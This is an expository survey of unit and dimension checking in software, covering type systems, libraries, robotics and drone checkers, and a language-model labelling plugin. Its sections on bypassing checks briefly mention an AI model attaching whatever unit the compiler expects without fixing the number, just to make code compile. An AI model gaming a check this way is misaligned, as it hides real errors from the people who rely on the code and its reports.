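Kennedy proved in his doctoral thesis that no dimension error can occur while a well-typed program, one that the type checker accepts, is running. His 1997 paper proves the stronger result that a well-typed program behaves the same way if the units change.

For a function from u to u², this means that

f(kx) = k² f(x)

for every positive k. Switching from metres to feet multiplies the input by about 3.28 and the result by 3.28², or about 10.8. More generally, a well-typed program that ends in a yes-or-no answer gives the same answer whatever positive numbers stand for the metre, kilogram and second. Byrnes's package, described in the previous section, tries a few random values for the units, but the theorem covers all of them.

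To prove it, we choose a positive scale factor for each base unit and pair every value in the program with its rescaled version. Applying a basic operation to rescaled values gives the rescaled result. For example, kx + ky = k(x + y), and (kx)(ly) = kl(xy). The comparison kx < ky has the same answer as x < y because k is positive. A program combines these operations, so running it on rescaled inputs also gives the rescaled result.

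Setting x = 1 in the equation above gives f(k) = k² f(1), so any function from u to u² must be a constant times the square for positive inputs. If a model writes a function of this type to calculate a circle's area from its radius, and the function returns an answer, its only possible error for a positive radius is in the constant, which should be π. Negative inputs can have a different constant. For example, x|x| has the same type but changes sign with x, so Danish and colleagues are not quite right that one constant describes such a function for all inputs.

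Kennedy also derived a version of Buckingham's theorem for types. One example is a program that calculates the square of a pendulum's period from its mass, length and angle of swing and the acceleration due to gravity. For positive inputs, the program is determined by a function from one dimensionless number to another, which is the function of the angle that dimensional analysis leaves unknown.

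A programmer cannot use ordinary arithmetic alone to write a useful square root function from u² to u. Numerical methods need a first guess in u, but adding, multiplying and dividing values in u² produces only even powers of u. The only value in u the program can construct is zero, which is useless as a guess. F# therefore supplies the square root as a built-in function. A programmer could also write one that takes a first guess as an additional input.

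Some libraries that check units don't have the invariance property. Danish and colleagues tested Squants, a Scala library, with a function that adds 2 to a length in whatever unit the length is in. Given 1 inch, the function returns 3 inches, or 7.62 cm. If the programmer first converts the inch to 2.54 cm, it returns 4.54 cm. Squants accepts the function because it lets the 2 take on the unit of the input.

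### What the guarantee leaves out

A well-typed program can still contain wrong numbers, as the circle's area shows, and it can still confuse torque with energy or define a unit incorrectly. A sample in the F# specification defines the newton as `kg / m s^2`, which in F# means kilograms divided by metre seconds squared. That is the pascal, a unit of pressure, whereas the newton is a kilogram metre per second squared. The compiler accepts the definition because it has no other source for what `N` means. It would then reject a program that correctly multiplied a mass by an acceleration and declared the result in newtons.

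Kennedy's proof assumes exact fractions, but real programs round their numbers. Two runs of the same program in different units can therefore differ in their last digits, and a comparison between two nearly equal numbers can be true in one run and false in the other.

Unit types in Kennedy's style also require all the numbers in a list or vector to have the same unit, but engineers often put positions and speeds into one vector and multiply it by a matrix. *Type Inference for Linear Algebra with Units of Measurement* (Griffioen, 2013) extends Kennedy's inference to vectors and matrices with mixed units.

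Proof assistants such as Lean, in which Bobbin and colleagues formalized dimensional analysis, can also check some numerical factors, because a user can prove that a formula follows from stated laws. For a falling stone, v = gt and s = ½gt² imply v² = 2gs. An attempt to prove v² = gs from the same laws would fail, but a unit type system would accept either formula. The user still has to state the right laws, and writing a proof takes much more effort than adding units to a program.

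### Five designs

Programmers can add units through the language itself, a library, a compiler extension, code comments, or runtime objects. The table gives an example of each.

| System | What the programmer writes | Cost at run time | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F# | units on constants and some function inputs | none | units |
| Boost.Units, a C++ library | a quantity type for each variable | none with a good optimising compiler | units |
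| Gundry's plugin for Haskell | units in types and constants, in an added syntax | none | units |
| CamFort, a tool for Fortran | comments on some of the variables | none | units |
| Pint and similar Python libraries | a unit attached to each number | extra time and memory for each operation | dimensions, with automatic conversion |

Unit checking in F# adds no run-time overhead because the compiler erases the units after checking them. Kennedy reported in 2008 that colleagues at Microsoft had used the feature for a few months in machine learning, games, physics simulation and finance, and said it caught real errors. Fewer of them than he expected asked for automatic conversion between units, and he had doubts about letting the compiler silently insert the arithmetic.

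F# treats a plain `float` as a number with no unit. The drawback, as Danish and colleagues point out, is that a programmer who adds units to one function in an old program must then change every place that calls it.

C++ has no built-in units, but its templates let a programmer define a family of types distinguished by a number. Josopait's *Checking C++ Programs for Dimensional Consistency* describes a small library that assigns 1 to length, 10 to mass and 100 to time. Multiplying two quantities adds these numbers, and dividing subtracts them. Acceleration is length divided by time squared, so its number is 1 − 2 × 100 = −199.

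In Josopait's example, a slice of bread takes √(2h/g), or about 0.45 seconds, to fall 1 metre from a table. The unit of h has the number 1 and that of g has −199. Division subtracts these numbers, so h/g has 200. The square root halves this to 100, the number for time, so the compiler accepts the line.

This library checks only dimensions. It stores every length in metres, so 1 metre plus 75 centimetres correctly gives 1.75 metres. Its simple numbering gives a length to the tenth power the same number as a mass, although that is unlikely to matter. The square root of a length is a more likely problem. Taking the root halves length's number, 1, but C++ whole-number division rounds ½ down to zero, so the library treats the result as a plain number. F# would report an error, and a library with fractional exponents would handle it correctly.

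Boost.Units, part of the Boost collection of free C++ libraries, is a fuller library of this kind. According to its documentation, it supports fractional powers and explicit conversions. It records the system of units as well as the dimension, which stops programmers from accidentally mixing feet and metres. Danish and colleagues find such libraries somewhat awkward to use because C++ can't solve for missing units the way F# does.

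*Quantities and units library* (Pusz, Berner et al., 2026) proposes a library for standard C++ that would also distinguish kinds of quantity, such as width from height or kinetic from potential energy. It would separate temperature readings from temperature differences too, which matters for the ideal gas law, where 28 °C has to go in as about 301 kelvins.

Haskell's type checker has the spelling problem that Kennedy described in 2001. In 2015 Adam Gundry wrote a plugin that passes equations between units to a separate solver and leaves the rest of type inference to Haskell. Danish and colleagues note that the plugin generates its equations in much the same way as F# does.

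CamFort was designed for old scientific code. Its annotations are Fortran comments, such as `!= unit metre / sec :: v0`, so existing compilers ignore them. For the formula x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀, CamFort suggests that the programmer annotate a, v₀ and x, and it then works out that x₀ is in metres and t in seconds. Someone working by hand would need only the units of v₀ and x, but CamFort also needs the unit of a because, in the main part of a program, it treats the unit of the ½ as unknown. If ½at² were miswritten as ½at there, CamFort would therefore apparently accept it by giving the ½ a unit of seconds. Inside functions, it treats such constants as unitless and would report the error.

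CamFort finds contradictions by writing all the equations as a matrix, with a row for each equation and a column for each unknown unit, and then adding columns for the known units. If the added columns raise the matrix's rank, the equations contradict one another. Solving all the equations at once can be slow. An artificial program with 15 functions took 1,010 seconds as a single file, but 8.5 seconds when Danish and colleagues split it into modules and solved each separately. A real tsunami model of 2,706 lines took 41 seconds.

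Danish and colleagues also tried CamFort on parts of a weather model with more than half a million lines of code. While annotating one file, they found an equation meant to convert grams to micrograms that multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small. A unit checker can't determine by itself which power of ten is right, so the people who read the code probably deserve some of the credit. In a second file, some intermediate wind-speed values had contradictory units. In a third, CamFort flagged an equation that mixed a change in kelvins with a change in degrees Celsius. This was a false alarm, because a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius.

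Python doesn't check types before a program runs. Libraries such as Pint therefore store a unit with each number and compare units at every operation. If a program adds feet to metres, Pint converts one to the other, and if it adds feet to seconds, Pint stops with an error. Such libraries are easier to build and more flexible, according to Danish and colleagues, but they find a mistake only when the faulty line runs, so an error stays hidden if the tests never reach it.

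### Where the checks end

A compiler checks only the program, and many of the program's numbers come from outside it. If a configuration file contains the line "altitude = 3000", the program reads a plain number and has to attach a unit to it. The F# function that does this, documented in Microsoft's *LanguagePrimitives.FloatWithMeasure&lt;'u&gt; Function (F#)*, accepts any number and returns it with whatever unit the programmer chose. If the file gives the altitude in feet and the programmer chose metres, the compiler can't detect the error.

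Messages between programs have the same weakness. Even if the sender and receiver are both well-typed, when a message contains only a number, the receiver may read a value in feet per second as metres per second. Pusz and colleagues suggest that standard types shared by NASA and its contractor might have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 after a mix-up of units. Shared types help when one program calls another directly, but for a file or message to be protected, its format must also record the unit.

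With a library that keeps units at run time, a Python program can write "3000 ft" to a file and check the unit when it reads the file back. F# erases its units before the program runs, so they aren't available for this check. For the same reason, a cast in F#, which tells the program to treat a value as another type, can't distinguish metres from seconds at run time.

Programmers need some way to bypass the checks. Kennedy's early users asked for a way to declare the units of external code, and CamFort lets programmers write a substitute file that lists the units for a library whose source they don't have. But the same features can hide a real error. A person or an AI model trying only to make the program compile can attach the unit the compiler expects and leave the number unchanged.

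### Adoption

Computer scientists have proposed adding units to programming languages since the 1970s, as McKeever recounts, but few programmers use such features. Around 2017, only 18 of 3,484 open-source robotics repositories (0.5%) used Boost.Units, a C++ library for checking units, even though all 3,484 contained C++ code that handled physical quantities such as positions and speeds.

Language committees have also been reluctant to add units. Danish and colleagues list one failed proposal for standard Fortran and another for Java. They consider the Fortran proposal impractical for existing programs because it would have required an annotation on every variable.

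Developers have practical reasons for avoiding unit libraries. McKeever cites interviews in which they complained of awkward syntax, slow run-time checks, poor fit with other tools, and the effort of learning a library and rewriting old code. Pusz and colleagues add that companies making safety-critical products often forbid outside software that lacks official certification. Some of these companies write their own simple wrappers, and others go back to plain numbers.

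Adding units to standard C++ would remove the certification problem for many of these companies. At a 2026 meeting in Croydon, 35 of the 36 voting committee members agreed that units were worth handling thoroughly in the standard library, and one was neutral. In June the committee's numerics group voted 8 to 3, with one neutral, to send the proposal to the next stage. *Report from the Brno 2026 ISO C++ Committee meeting* (2026) gives C++29, the version planned for 2029, as the target. The current proposal covers only the general framework, and later ones would define units such as the metre.

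## Finding unit errors in code that states no units

Most code, including most code that AI models write, states no units, so a unit checker must first get them from another source. Researchers have taken them from the documentation of shared data formats, from variable names, from simulated runs and, most recently, from a language model's reading of the code.

### Units from message formats

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs exchange messages in standard formats with fixed units. For example, a velocity message called Twist always gives forward speed in metres per second. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, used these formats to build Phriky-Units, a unit checker for C++ robot code. They spent three to four days listing the units of 246 message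 fields and function results. The list works for any program that uses the same formats, and developers don't have to add anything to their code.

Phriky-Units goes through a program one statement at a time. A variable that receives a message field gets the field's unit, and the tool carries that unit through later assignments and arithmetic. Many variables still have no known unit. The tool treats the product of a known unit and an unknown one as unknown, but if the program adds the two, the tool treats them as matching. A report has high confidence if every unit in it is known.

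One of the errors was in code that a robot called Romeo used to calculate the distance to a goal. The formula should add the squares of two distances, but the code squared only one of them and so added metres to square metres. For a goal 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, squaring only the 3 gives √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 metres, instead of 5. The developers fixed the code as soon as the researchers asked about it.

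Ore and colleagues ran the tool on 213 robot systems, totalling 934,124 lines of code, and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. They read the code behind each report and judged 40 of the 46 high-confidence reports to be true (87%). The other six came from hand-written vector products, in which developers had deliberately put square metres into a variable for metres. Only 64 of the 171 low-confidence reports were true (37%), mainly because so many variables and constants had units that the code didn't state. They couldn't calculate recall because nobody knows how many errors the 213 systems contain.

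A "true" report here means that the units disagree, which doesn't always make the robot misbehave. In 33 of the 40 true high-confidence reports, one variable had been given two different units, sometimes just because the programmer had reused a temporary variable. The researchers therefore showed eight examples to ten people from six robotics laboratories and asked if the inconsistencies were problematic. The answers were 56% "yes", 34% "maybe" and 10% "no".

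A larger run of Phriky-Units covered the 3,484 robotics repositories from the previous section, which contain 5.95 million lines of C++. It reported 357 inconsistencies in 211 of the repositories (6%).

| Inconsistency | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One variable receives different units | 267 | 75% |
| Addition or subtraction of different units | 61 | 17% |
| Comparison of different units | 29 | 8% |

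Twist messages played a part in 41% of the cases, often because a developer had used one to hold a change in position instead of a velocity. About 30% of the code was duplicated, so some of the 357 are probably copies of the same mistake. The 6% is still probably an underestimate, because the tool can't assign units to data that doesn't come from a ROS format.

### Variable names as evidence

A variable name like `wheel_diam` is a strong hint that the variable holds a length. In *Phys* (2018), Kate, Ore and colleagues built a checker of the same name that combines such hints with the ROS formats. Programmers don't always choose accurate names, so the checker gives each hint a probability.

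Phys has a table of 41 common strings and their units, such as "distance" for metres. When a name matches one of them, the hint gets a probability of

0.5 + 0.5 × (number of matching letters ÷ 12),

where 12 is the length of the longest string in the table and 0.5 means no evidence. The variable `linearSpeedXMps_` matches the five letters of "speed", so the probability that it is in metres per second starts at 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/12, or about 0.71. Other hints count for more. The input to a sine is very probably in radians (0.95), and a number that the program multiplies by π/180 is probably in degrees (0.9). Phys links these hints in a graph and passes probabilities along the connections, so several weak hints about related variables can support one another. Each variable then gets its most probable unit, as long as the probability is above 0.5.

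In one robot's control code, Phys flagged a subtraction involving a wheel's turning rate and a variable called `q1`. The name `q1` doesn't indicate a unit, but the program calculates the variable from others, including one with "Speed" in its name. Phys assigned a probability of 0.81 to `q1` being in metres per second, which doesn't match a turning rate. The programmer had apparently forgotten to divide by the wheel's radius. If the radius is 0.1 metres, the wheels must turn at 10 radians per second for the robot to travel at 1 m/s, but this code would set the target to 1. The wheels still turn in the right direction, so the mistake is hard to notice. According to Kate and colleagues, engineers often respond by adjusting the motor controller, which can make the robot unstable.

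In 30 test files, Phys found units for 783 variables that weren't in ROS formats, compared with 302 for Phriky-Units. Phys was right about 89% of the 500 variables to which Phriky-Units had given no unit. In another 60 files, Phys reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 156 (82%) were real, while Phriky-Units reported 78, of which 75 (96%) were real. Names therefore helped Phys find about twice as many inconsistencies, but it also made more wrong reports. The comparison somewhat favours Phys, because the researchers chose the 60 files from those in which Phys had already reported something.

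Phys treats centimetres and metres as the same unit, so it can't find a missing factor of 100.

### Units from simulated flights

Drone software often mixes scales. MAVLink, a protocol for messages between a drone and its pilot's computer, gives distances in metres in more than 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that tracks scale as well as dimension. It stores the centimetre as a length with a scale of −2, because a centimetre is 10⁻² metres. When code multiplies two quantities, the tool adds their scales, just as it adds the exponents of their dimensions.

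SA4U gets some units from the files that define the protocol's messages. It gets others by running the drone's software in a simulator, where it records the program's variables once a second and compares them with 15 simulated values whose units it knows, such as the drone's altitude. It then applies three rules:

- If a variable always stays close to the simulated altitude, it has the same unit.
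- If it is always a fixed multiple of the altitude, such as 100 times as large, it has the correspondingly scaled unit.
- If the altitude later reaches the variable's value, the variable is probably a target altitude and has the same unit.

A bug in the ArduPilot autopilot shows why scale matters. The code predicted how far the drone would be from an obstacle by subtracting the distance it would travel, in metres, from its current distance, in centimetres. Suppose the obstacle is 10 metres below and the drone descends at 2 m/s for 4 seconds. The correct remaining distance is 10 − 8 = 2 metres. The code would calculate 1000 − 8 = 992 centimetres, or 9.92 metres, so the drone could come dangerously close without detecting the problem. SA4U flags the subtraction, but Phys would accept it.

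Taylor and colleagues ran SA4U on ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, and found 14 previously unreported errors. Only two were scale errors, one of them in a GPS driver that failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. At least 12 involved a frame of reference, which defines where a measurement starts and which way its axes point, so most of the 14 weren't unit errors in the usual sense.

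SA4U also found five of six known bugs. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring recall, but six bugs are too few for a reliable estimate. In five randomly chosen files, 20 of the tool's 32 reports were correct, counting duplicates. Some of the false reports came from the simulation step, which could assign the wrong unit to a variable, such as centimetres to an emergency altitude that was in metres.

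A follow-up tool called Scalpel suggests repairs. *Dimensional Analysis Made Easy* (Taylor, 2024) describes code that compared a height difference in centimetres with a limit in metres, which made the limit 100 times too strict. Scalpel attaches an unknown factor to the units and solves for the value that makes the two sides agree, so here it suggests multiplying the limit by 100. This makes the units consistent, but it fixes the program only if SA4U has inferred the right units.

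### Coordinate frames

Two positions can both be in metres but not be directly comparable because they use different coordinate frames. In ROS, a robot's body frame uses x for forward, y for left and z for up, while a camera's image frame uses x for right, y for down and z for forward. An obstacle 2 metres straight ahead of the camera is at (0, 0, 2) in the camera's frame. A program that treats those numbers as body coordinates places the obstacle 2 metres overhead.

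*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) treats the coordinate frame as part of a variable's type, much as F# treats the unit. The tool infers frames from the labels ROS programs attach to data and from ROS conventions about axes. When a program rotates coordinates, the tool works out where the new axes point and compares them with the convention. In one project, the code rotated a camera's position into the axes of a mapping program but never rotated it back. The tool caught this because the final axes pointed right, down and forward instead of forward, left and up.

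PhysFrame made 190 reports on 180 projects, and Kate and colleagues judged 154 of the reports (81%) to be true. Most of these were about missing information, not wrong calculations. In 100 cases the developer had left out a frame label, and in 29 a variable's name had two frames in the wrong order. Only 8 of the 17 reports of an incorrect transformation were true. The researchers sent 52 reports to developers and got 18 replies. In 15 of those cases, the developers acknowledged or fixed the problem.

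### Mismatches that developers intend

Developers sometimes mix units on purpose, and they soon stop trusting a tool that keeps flagging such code. In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues studied this problem using 180 mismatches, some of them low-confidence, that Phys had reported in 115 files. They divided the genuine mismatches into three types with eight categories. Unintentional mismatches are mistakes, unforced ones are deliberate but avoidable, and paradigmatic ones come from standard methods in robotics.

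| Type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | General programming error | A change in angle goes into a field for a turning rate |
| Unintentional | Message misuse | A difference between two positions goes into a velocity message |
| Unforced | Constant reuse | The same limit of 0.1 applies to metres per second and radians per second |
| Unforced | Message abuse | A robot on a flat floor stores its heading in the unused height field |
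| Paradigmatic | Differential drive | The code adds a turning rate to a forward speed |
| Paradigmatic | Control | An error in angle times a plain number gives a turning rate |
| Paradigmatic | Geometry by hand | The code adds the sine of an angle to a position |
| Paradigmatic | Small-angle approximation | An angle replaces its own sine |

General programming errors, the main target of such tools, were a minority of the mismatches. The small-angle approximation occurred only once.

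A differential-drive robot steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. One program in the study sets the left wheel to v − ω and the right wheel to −(v + ω), where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ω is the turning rate in radians per second. The minus sign in front of the bracket is presumably there because the right motor faces the other way. Phys flags both lines because they combine a speed with a turning rate. Canelas and colleagues say that combining them is standard practice, that the mismatch is unavoidable, and that tools should recognise the pattern and ignore it.

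"Unavoidable" seems too strong. If the wheels are a distance d apart, their speeds should be v − ωd/2 and v + ωd/2. Since ωd/2 is in metres per second, this version passes the check. The shorter version leaves out d/2, which is correct only if the wheels are 2 metres apart or another part of the system makes up for it. If the wheels are 0.5 metres apart and the robot should turn at 1 radian per second, the shorter version makes the wheel speeds differ by 2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, and the robot turns four times too fast. A developer who tunes the robot by hand may never notice, but someone who later uses the code on a different robot might.

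Other mismatches in the table also have a hidden factor. The geometry example adds the cosine and sine of the robot's heading to its x and y position. This gives the point 1 metre ahead of the robot, but the code omits the factor of 1 metre. In the control example, the plain number should have the unit "per second". Bridgman's argument about the tides applies here too, since constants equal to 1 can make almost any equation homogeneous. An intentional mismatch is often an equation that omits such a constant. A tool would do better to ask the developer to state the constant than to ignore the pattern, because the stated constant would also show when the code is safe to reuse.

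Whether a report counts as a false alarm also depends on who is judging. In one file, a variable called `max_velocity` limits both forward speed and turning rate. Kate and colleagues counted the reports about it as false when they evaluated Phys, because the tool had given the variable only one of its two units. Canelas and colleagues cite the same variable as a real, avoidable mismatch. The accuracy figures for these tools are therefore only roughly comparable.

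### A language model that labels the code

Financial code has dimensions too. Many cryptocurrency services run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, a post by the software security company Trail of Bits, treats each type of token as its own dimension. For example, an exchange might hold x tokens of type A and y of type B. The price of B in terms of A is x/y, and the exchange's "liquidity" is √(xy). A programmer who divides x by the liquidity to calculate the price gets √(x/y), the square root of the correct value. With 400 of A and 100 of B, the result is 2 instead of 4.

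Some unit mismatches in this code are also intentional. Adding amounts of two different tokens is normally meaningless, but some exchanges do it correctly because they handle only tokens designed to have nearly equal value.

Smart contracts also have scale errors. Solidity, the language they are usually written in, has no practical way to store fractions, so a contract typically records 1.5 tokens as 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and treats the last 18 digits as decimal places. Other tokens and prices use different numbers of decimal places.

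In 2026 Trail of Bits released a tool that has a language model write the missing labels. A label such as `D18{tok}` means an amount of tokens with 18 decimal places, so it records both dimension and scale. The tool, which Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* announced, works in four phases:

1. **Discovery.** A model lists the base units in the project, such as tokens, shares and seconds, and saves them in a file.
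2. **Annotation.** Several model agents go through the code in batches and add comments with units to variables, function inputs and complicated formulas.
3. **Propagation.** Agents extend these labels through assignments and function calls, and try to repair labels that were too general or badly guessed.
4. **Validation.** Agents look for labels that disagree, decide which disagreements are real errors and rank them by severity.

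The company contrasts this with asking a model to "find the bugs", which relies on the model's judgement of what looks suspicious. With labels, the model mostly has the narrower task of identifying what each number measures. If the labels are right, a dimensional error appears as a mismatch between two of them.

An audit of the lending service CAP Labs includes an example of the errors the tool is meant to find. One function calculates the price of a share in a fund. It should do this by converting one full share into tokens, and for a token with 18 decimal places, one full share is the number 10¹⁸. The code instead passes 18, the number of decimal places. The labels don't match because 18 is a plain count and the conversion expects an amount.

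The mistake is easy to miss because the code later divides by 18 as well. The two 18s would cancel if the computer kept fractions, but Solidity works in whole numbers. Suppose a share is worth 1.05 tokens. The function calculates 18 × 1.05 = 18.9, rounds it down to 18 and divides by 18, which gives exactly 1, so the 5% gain is lost. The price won't change until a share is worth 19/18, or about 1.056 tokens.

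Human auditors found this error before the tool existed, so it isn't evidence that the tool works. It was one of 29 issues reported in Trail of Bits' *CAP Labs Covered Agent Protocol* (2025), a nine-week review. The tool's instructions now list passing decimals in place of an amount as a warning sign.

### How well the labelling tool works

Trail of Bits tested the tool on dimensional errors from several unpublished audits, with ten runs on each codebase. The tool's recall was 93% (standard deviation 12%), compared with 50% (standard deviation 20%) for a plain prompt. If these figures hold elsewhere, labelling nearly doubles the number of errors found and makes results more consistent from run to run.

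The announcement doesn't give the tool's precision, which is the share of its reports that are real errors. Recall means little without precision, since a tool that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%. Precision matters especially here because other unit checkers produce many false alarms when they have to guess units. The omission is surprising because Trail of Bits criticises other model-based tools for poor precision.

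The company also doesn't say how many codebases or errors it used, which model it tested or how it worded the plain prompt. If that prompt asked for bugs in general, part of the improvement could come from telling the model to look for dimensional errors. The test used errors that auditors had already found, so it doesn't measure recall on errors that people overlook.

The announcement says that the tool flags mismatches "mechanically", but the published workflow gives this job to more model agents. They search the labelled code for errors and confirm or reject the mismatches from the third phase. A compiler that finds m² = s will always reject it, but a model can overlook a mismatch or wrongly dismiss it. To prevent this, the current instructions list excuses the model mustn't accept without checking, such as "The tests pass" and "It's obvious from context". It would be safer to have the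 model write the labels and an ordinary program compare them. The comparison would then be reliable, although the labels could still be wrong.

### When models write both the code and the labels

If a model wrote the code, the model that labels its units may share the same misunderstandings. Suppose a model writes software for a drone whose altimeter reports centimetres, but assumes the readings are in metres. It names the variable `altitude_m` and uses it consistently. A second model reads the name, makes the same assumption and labels the variable as metres. The check passes because the labels are consistent, even though every altitude is 100 times too large.

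The effect on recall could be large. Suppose the first model misunderstands the units of 10 inputs in a program. If the second model labels 9 of these correctly, the check can expose up to 9 errors. If it shares 8 of the misunderstandings, the check can expose at most 2. Trail of Bits doesn't say whether models wrote any of the code in its test, so its 93% may not apply to model-written code.

Labelling should work better against slips than against misunderstandings, even if the same model writes and labels the code. In one program that Canelas and colleagues examined, the developer had calculated a turning rate, `vth`, but stored the change in angle, `dth`, in the field for the turning rate. A model could easily make the same slip, but a second model would probably still label both variables correctly, because it only has to understand what each one means.

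The source of the labels matters more than which model writes them. In the CAP Labs code, a model that looks up the fund's standard interface will find that the function takes an amount. A model that looks only at how the code calls the function might infer that it takes a number of decimal places, and the check would then find no mismatch. Ore and colleagues describe an older tool, UniFi, that infers units entirely from the program being checked. It can find an error only if the inferred units conflict with each other, and a model that takes its labels from the code under test has much the same limit.

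Phriky-Units and SA4U are less prone to this problem because they take units from outside the program. In the drone example, SA4U could detect that `altitude_m` was always 100 times the simulated altitude in metres, if the simulated altimeter also reported centimetres. Developers could give a labelling model similar evidence, such as the sensor's data sheet or the protocol's definition files, and have it label the program's inputs before showing it the formulas.

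The list of units from the first phase is much shorter than the code, so a person can also check it. An early check is worthwhile because the tool reuses an existing list on later runs, and Trail of Bits recommends saving the list and all the labels with the project. If nobody catches a wrong label, later models will read it as documentation and may write new code to match.

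## Which errors a check detects and which it misses

Even if every label is right, a dimensional check misses many errors. It compares lists of exponents only at plus, minus and equals signs, in comparisons such as A < B, and at the inputs of functions such as sine. It detects an error only if the error makes two lists differ at one of those places.

A dimensional check misses an error that changes the dimensions of both sides in the same way. Suppose a program has to find which of two vehicles has more kinetic energy, but compares mv instead of ½mv². A 1,000 kg car at 30 m/s has 450,000 J and a 2,000 kg van at 20 m/s has 400,000 J, so the right answer is the car. The program compares 30,000 kg m/s with 40,000 kg m/s and picks the van. The comparison passes the check because both numbers are momenta and have the same units.

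### Errors that leave the exponents alone

Most errors that pass a dimensional check don't change any exponents. The missing 2π in the pendulum formula was one example. A solver can also leave out a physical correction factor. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in medical physics calculations, has 150 planted errors, 44 of which leave out a factor, such as the fraction of a radioactive drug that an organ takes up. These factors are pure numbers, so a dimensional check would miss all 44 errors.

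A model that reads through the work may not catch the omitted factors that a unit check misses. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, missed 11 of the 44 omitted factors (25%) but only 3 of the 58 other formula errors (5%). Omitted factors therefore seem hard for both methods, and combining the two methods may help less than one would hope.

A unit check also misses sign errors, because addition and subtraction follow the same rule for units. Some models make many of these errors. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) counted 270 in calculations of determinants, with none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 221 from four third-tier models. Arithmetic errors also pass, because the check doesn't test values. If a model multiplies 7 metres by 8 metres and gets 54 square metres, the unit is right but the value should be 56.

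A dimensional check can miss an omitted term. In v = u + at, all three terms are speeds, so v = at also passes. The check also misses a swap between two quantities with the same dimension, such as the initial and final speeds.

A different law can also have the right dimensions. McKeever gives the example of a turbine with moment of inertia I (its resistance to changes in rotation) that turns at angular speed ω. Its kinetic energy is ½Iω², but a programmer might write ½I/t², where t is how long a torque has acted on it. In the SI, ω² and 1/t² are both "per second squared", so the two formulas have the same dimension. With I = 2 kg m², ω = 10 rad/s and t = 5 s, the correct energy is 100 J and the wrong formula gives 0.04 J.

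### A grain sinking in water

The formula for the steady speed of a small sphere sinking through a fluid shows most of these errors:

v = 2(ρp − ρf)gr²/(9μ).

Here ρp and ρf are the densities of the particle and the fluid, g is the acceleration of gravity, r is the radius of the sphere and μ is the fluid's viscosity. The exponents of length, mass and time are (−3, 1, 0) for the density difference, (1, 0, −2) for g, (2, 0, 0) for r² and (−1, 1, −1) for μ. Adding the first three lists and subtracting the last gives (1, 0, −1), the exponents of a speed.

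A grain of silt with a radius of 0.025 mm and a density of 2,650 kg/m³ sinks at 2.25 mm/s in water with a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a viscosity of 0.001 Pa s. The table shows what happens if a solver makes a mistake.

| Mistake | Result | Dimensional check | Unit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in place of r² | a number per second | fails | fails |
| g left out | a time | fails | fails |
| Kinematic viscosity, μ/ρf, in place of μ | a mass per area per time | fails | fails |
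| Radius of 0.025 mm entered as 0.025 m | 2,250 m/s | passes | fails |
| 1/18 in place of 2/9 | 0.56 mm/s | passes | passes |
| Diameter in place of radius | 9.0 mm/s | passes | passes |
| ρf − ρp in place of ρp − ρf | −2.25 mm/s | passes | passes |
| Buoyancy neglected (ρp in place of ρp − ρf) | 3.6 mm/s | passes | passes |
| 25² worked out as 525 | 1.9 mm/s | passes | passes |
| √(2gr) in place of the whole formula | 22 mm/s | passes | passes |
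| Formula used for a grain of radius 1 mm | 3.6 m/s | passes | passes |

Seven of the eleven mistakes in the table pass both checks. This isn't an estimate of how often models' mistakes would pass, because the table illustrates different kinds of error, and some kinds are much more common than others. For example, *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, found almost no unit or dimension errors in 137 wrong answers from four models.

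Using the factor of 1/18 is an easy mistake because it belongs to another correct version of the formula, (ρp − ρf)gD²/(18μ), which uses the diameter D. Combining the constant from one version with the length from the other makes the speed wrong by a factor of four.

The last row has no mistake in the formula or the arithmetic, but the formula holds only for slow flow, where the Reynolds number, ρfvD/μ, is well below 1. The Reynolds number is 0.11 for the silt grain but about 7,200 for the larger grain at its predicted speed, so that prediction can't be right. A real grain of that size sinks at roughly 0.3 m/s. Calculating the Reynolds number reveals the problem only if the checker knows the formula's limit.

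Some of the errors in the table fail a check only if the quantities are labelled correctly. If a solver takes the kinematic viscosity of water, 10⁻⁶ m²/s, but calls it μ and labels it in pascal seconds, the formula passes both checks and gives 2.25 m/s, which is 1,000 times too fast. Likewise, the millimetre error fails the unit check only if the 0.025 is still labelled "mm".

*AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that guards against wrong dimensional labels. Before the system searches a dataset for dimensionless laws, a language model assigns exponents to each quantity. The system then looks up reference records using the quantity's name and meaning, but not the proposed exponents, and compares the model's exponents with the recorded ones one by one. By default, it allows up to two revisions. This could correct the dimension of a column headed "viscosity", but it would not catch wrong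 numbers in a column with the right dimension.

### Angles and frequencies

Unit checks miss some angle errors because the SI treats the radian as the number 1. If a programmer writes sin(30) and means 30 degrees, the computer takes the sine of 30 radians and returns −0.99 instead of 0.5. A unit check can catch this error if the 30 is labeled as degrees and the checker treats degrees and radians as different units.

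Confusing frequency with angular frequency introduces a factor of 2π, and the error is larger when a formula squares that factor. A point 0.1 m from the centre of a centrifuge that turns 50 times a second has an acceleration of rω² = 9,870 m/s². Using 50 for ω gives 250 m/s², which is about 39 times too small, but a dimensional check misses the error because the result still has the dimension of acceleration.

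Quincey (2021), in *Angles in the SI*, proposes giving angle its own dimension. He argues that familiar equations look consistent without one only because physicists have dropped a constant, θ, equal to 1 radian. The full version of ω = 2πf is ω = 2πθf, so frequency is in "per second" and angular frequency in "radians per second". Under this proposal, torque is in joules per radian, so adding it to energy is an error. McKeever's wrong turbine formula also fails the check, because moment of inertia is in kg m²/rad², which puts ½I/t² in joules per square radian.

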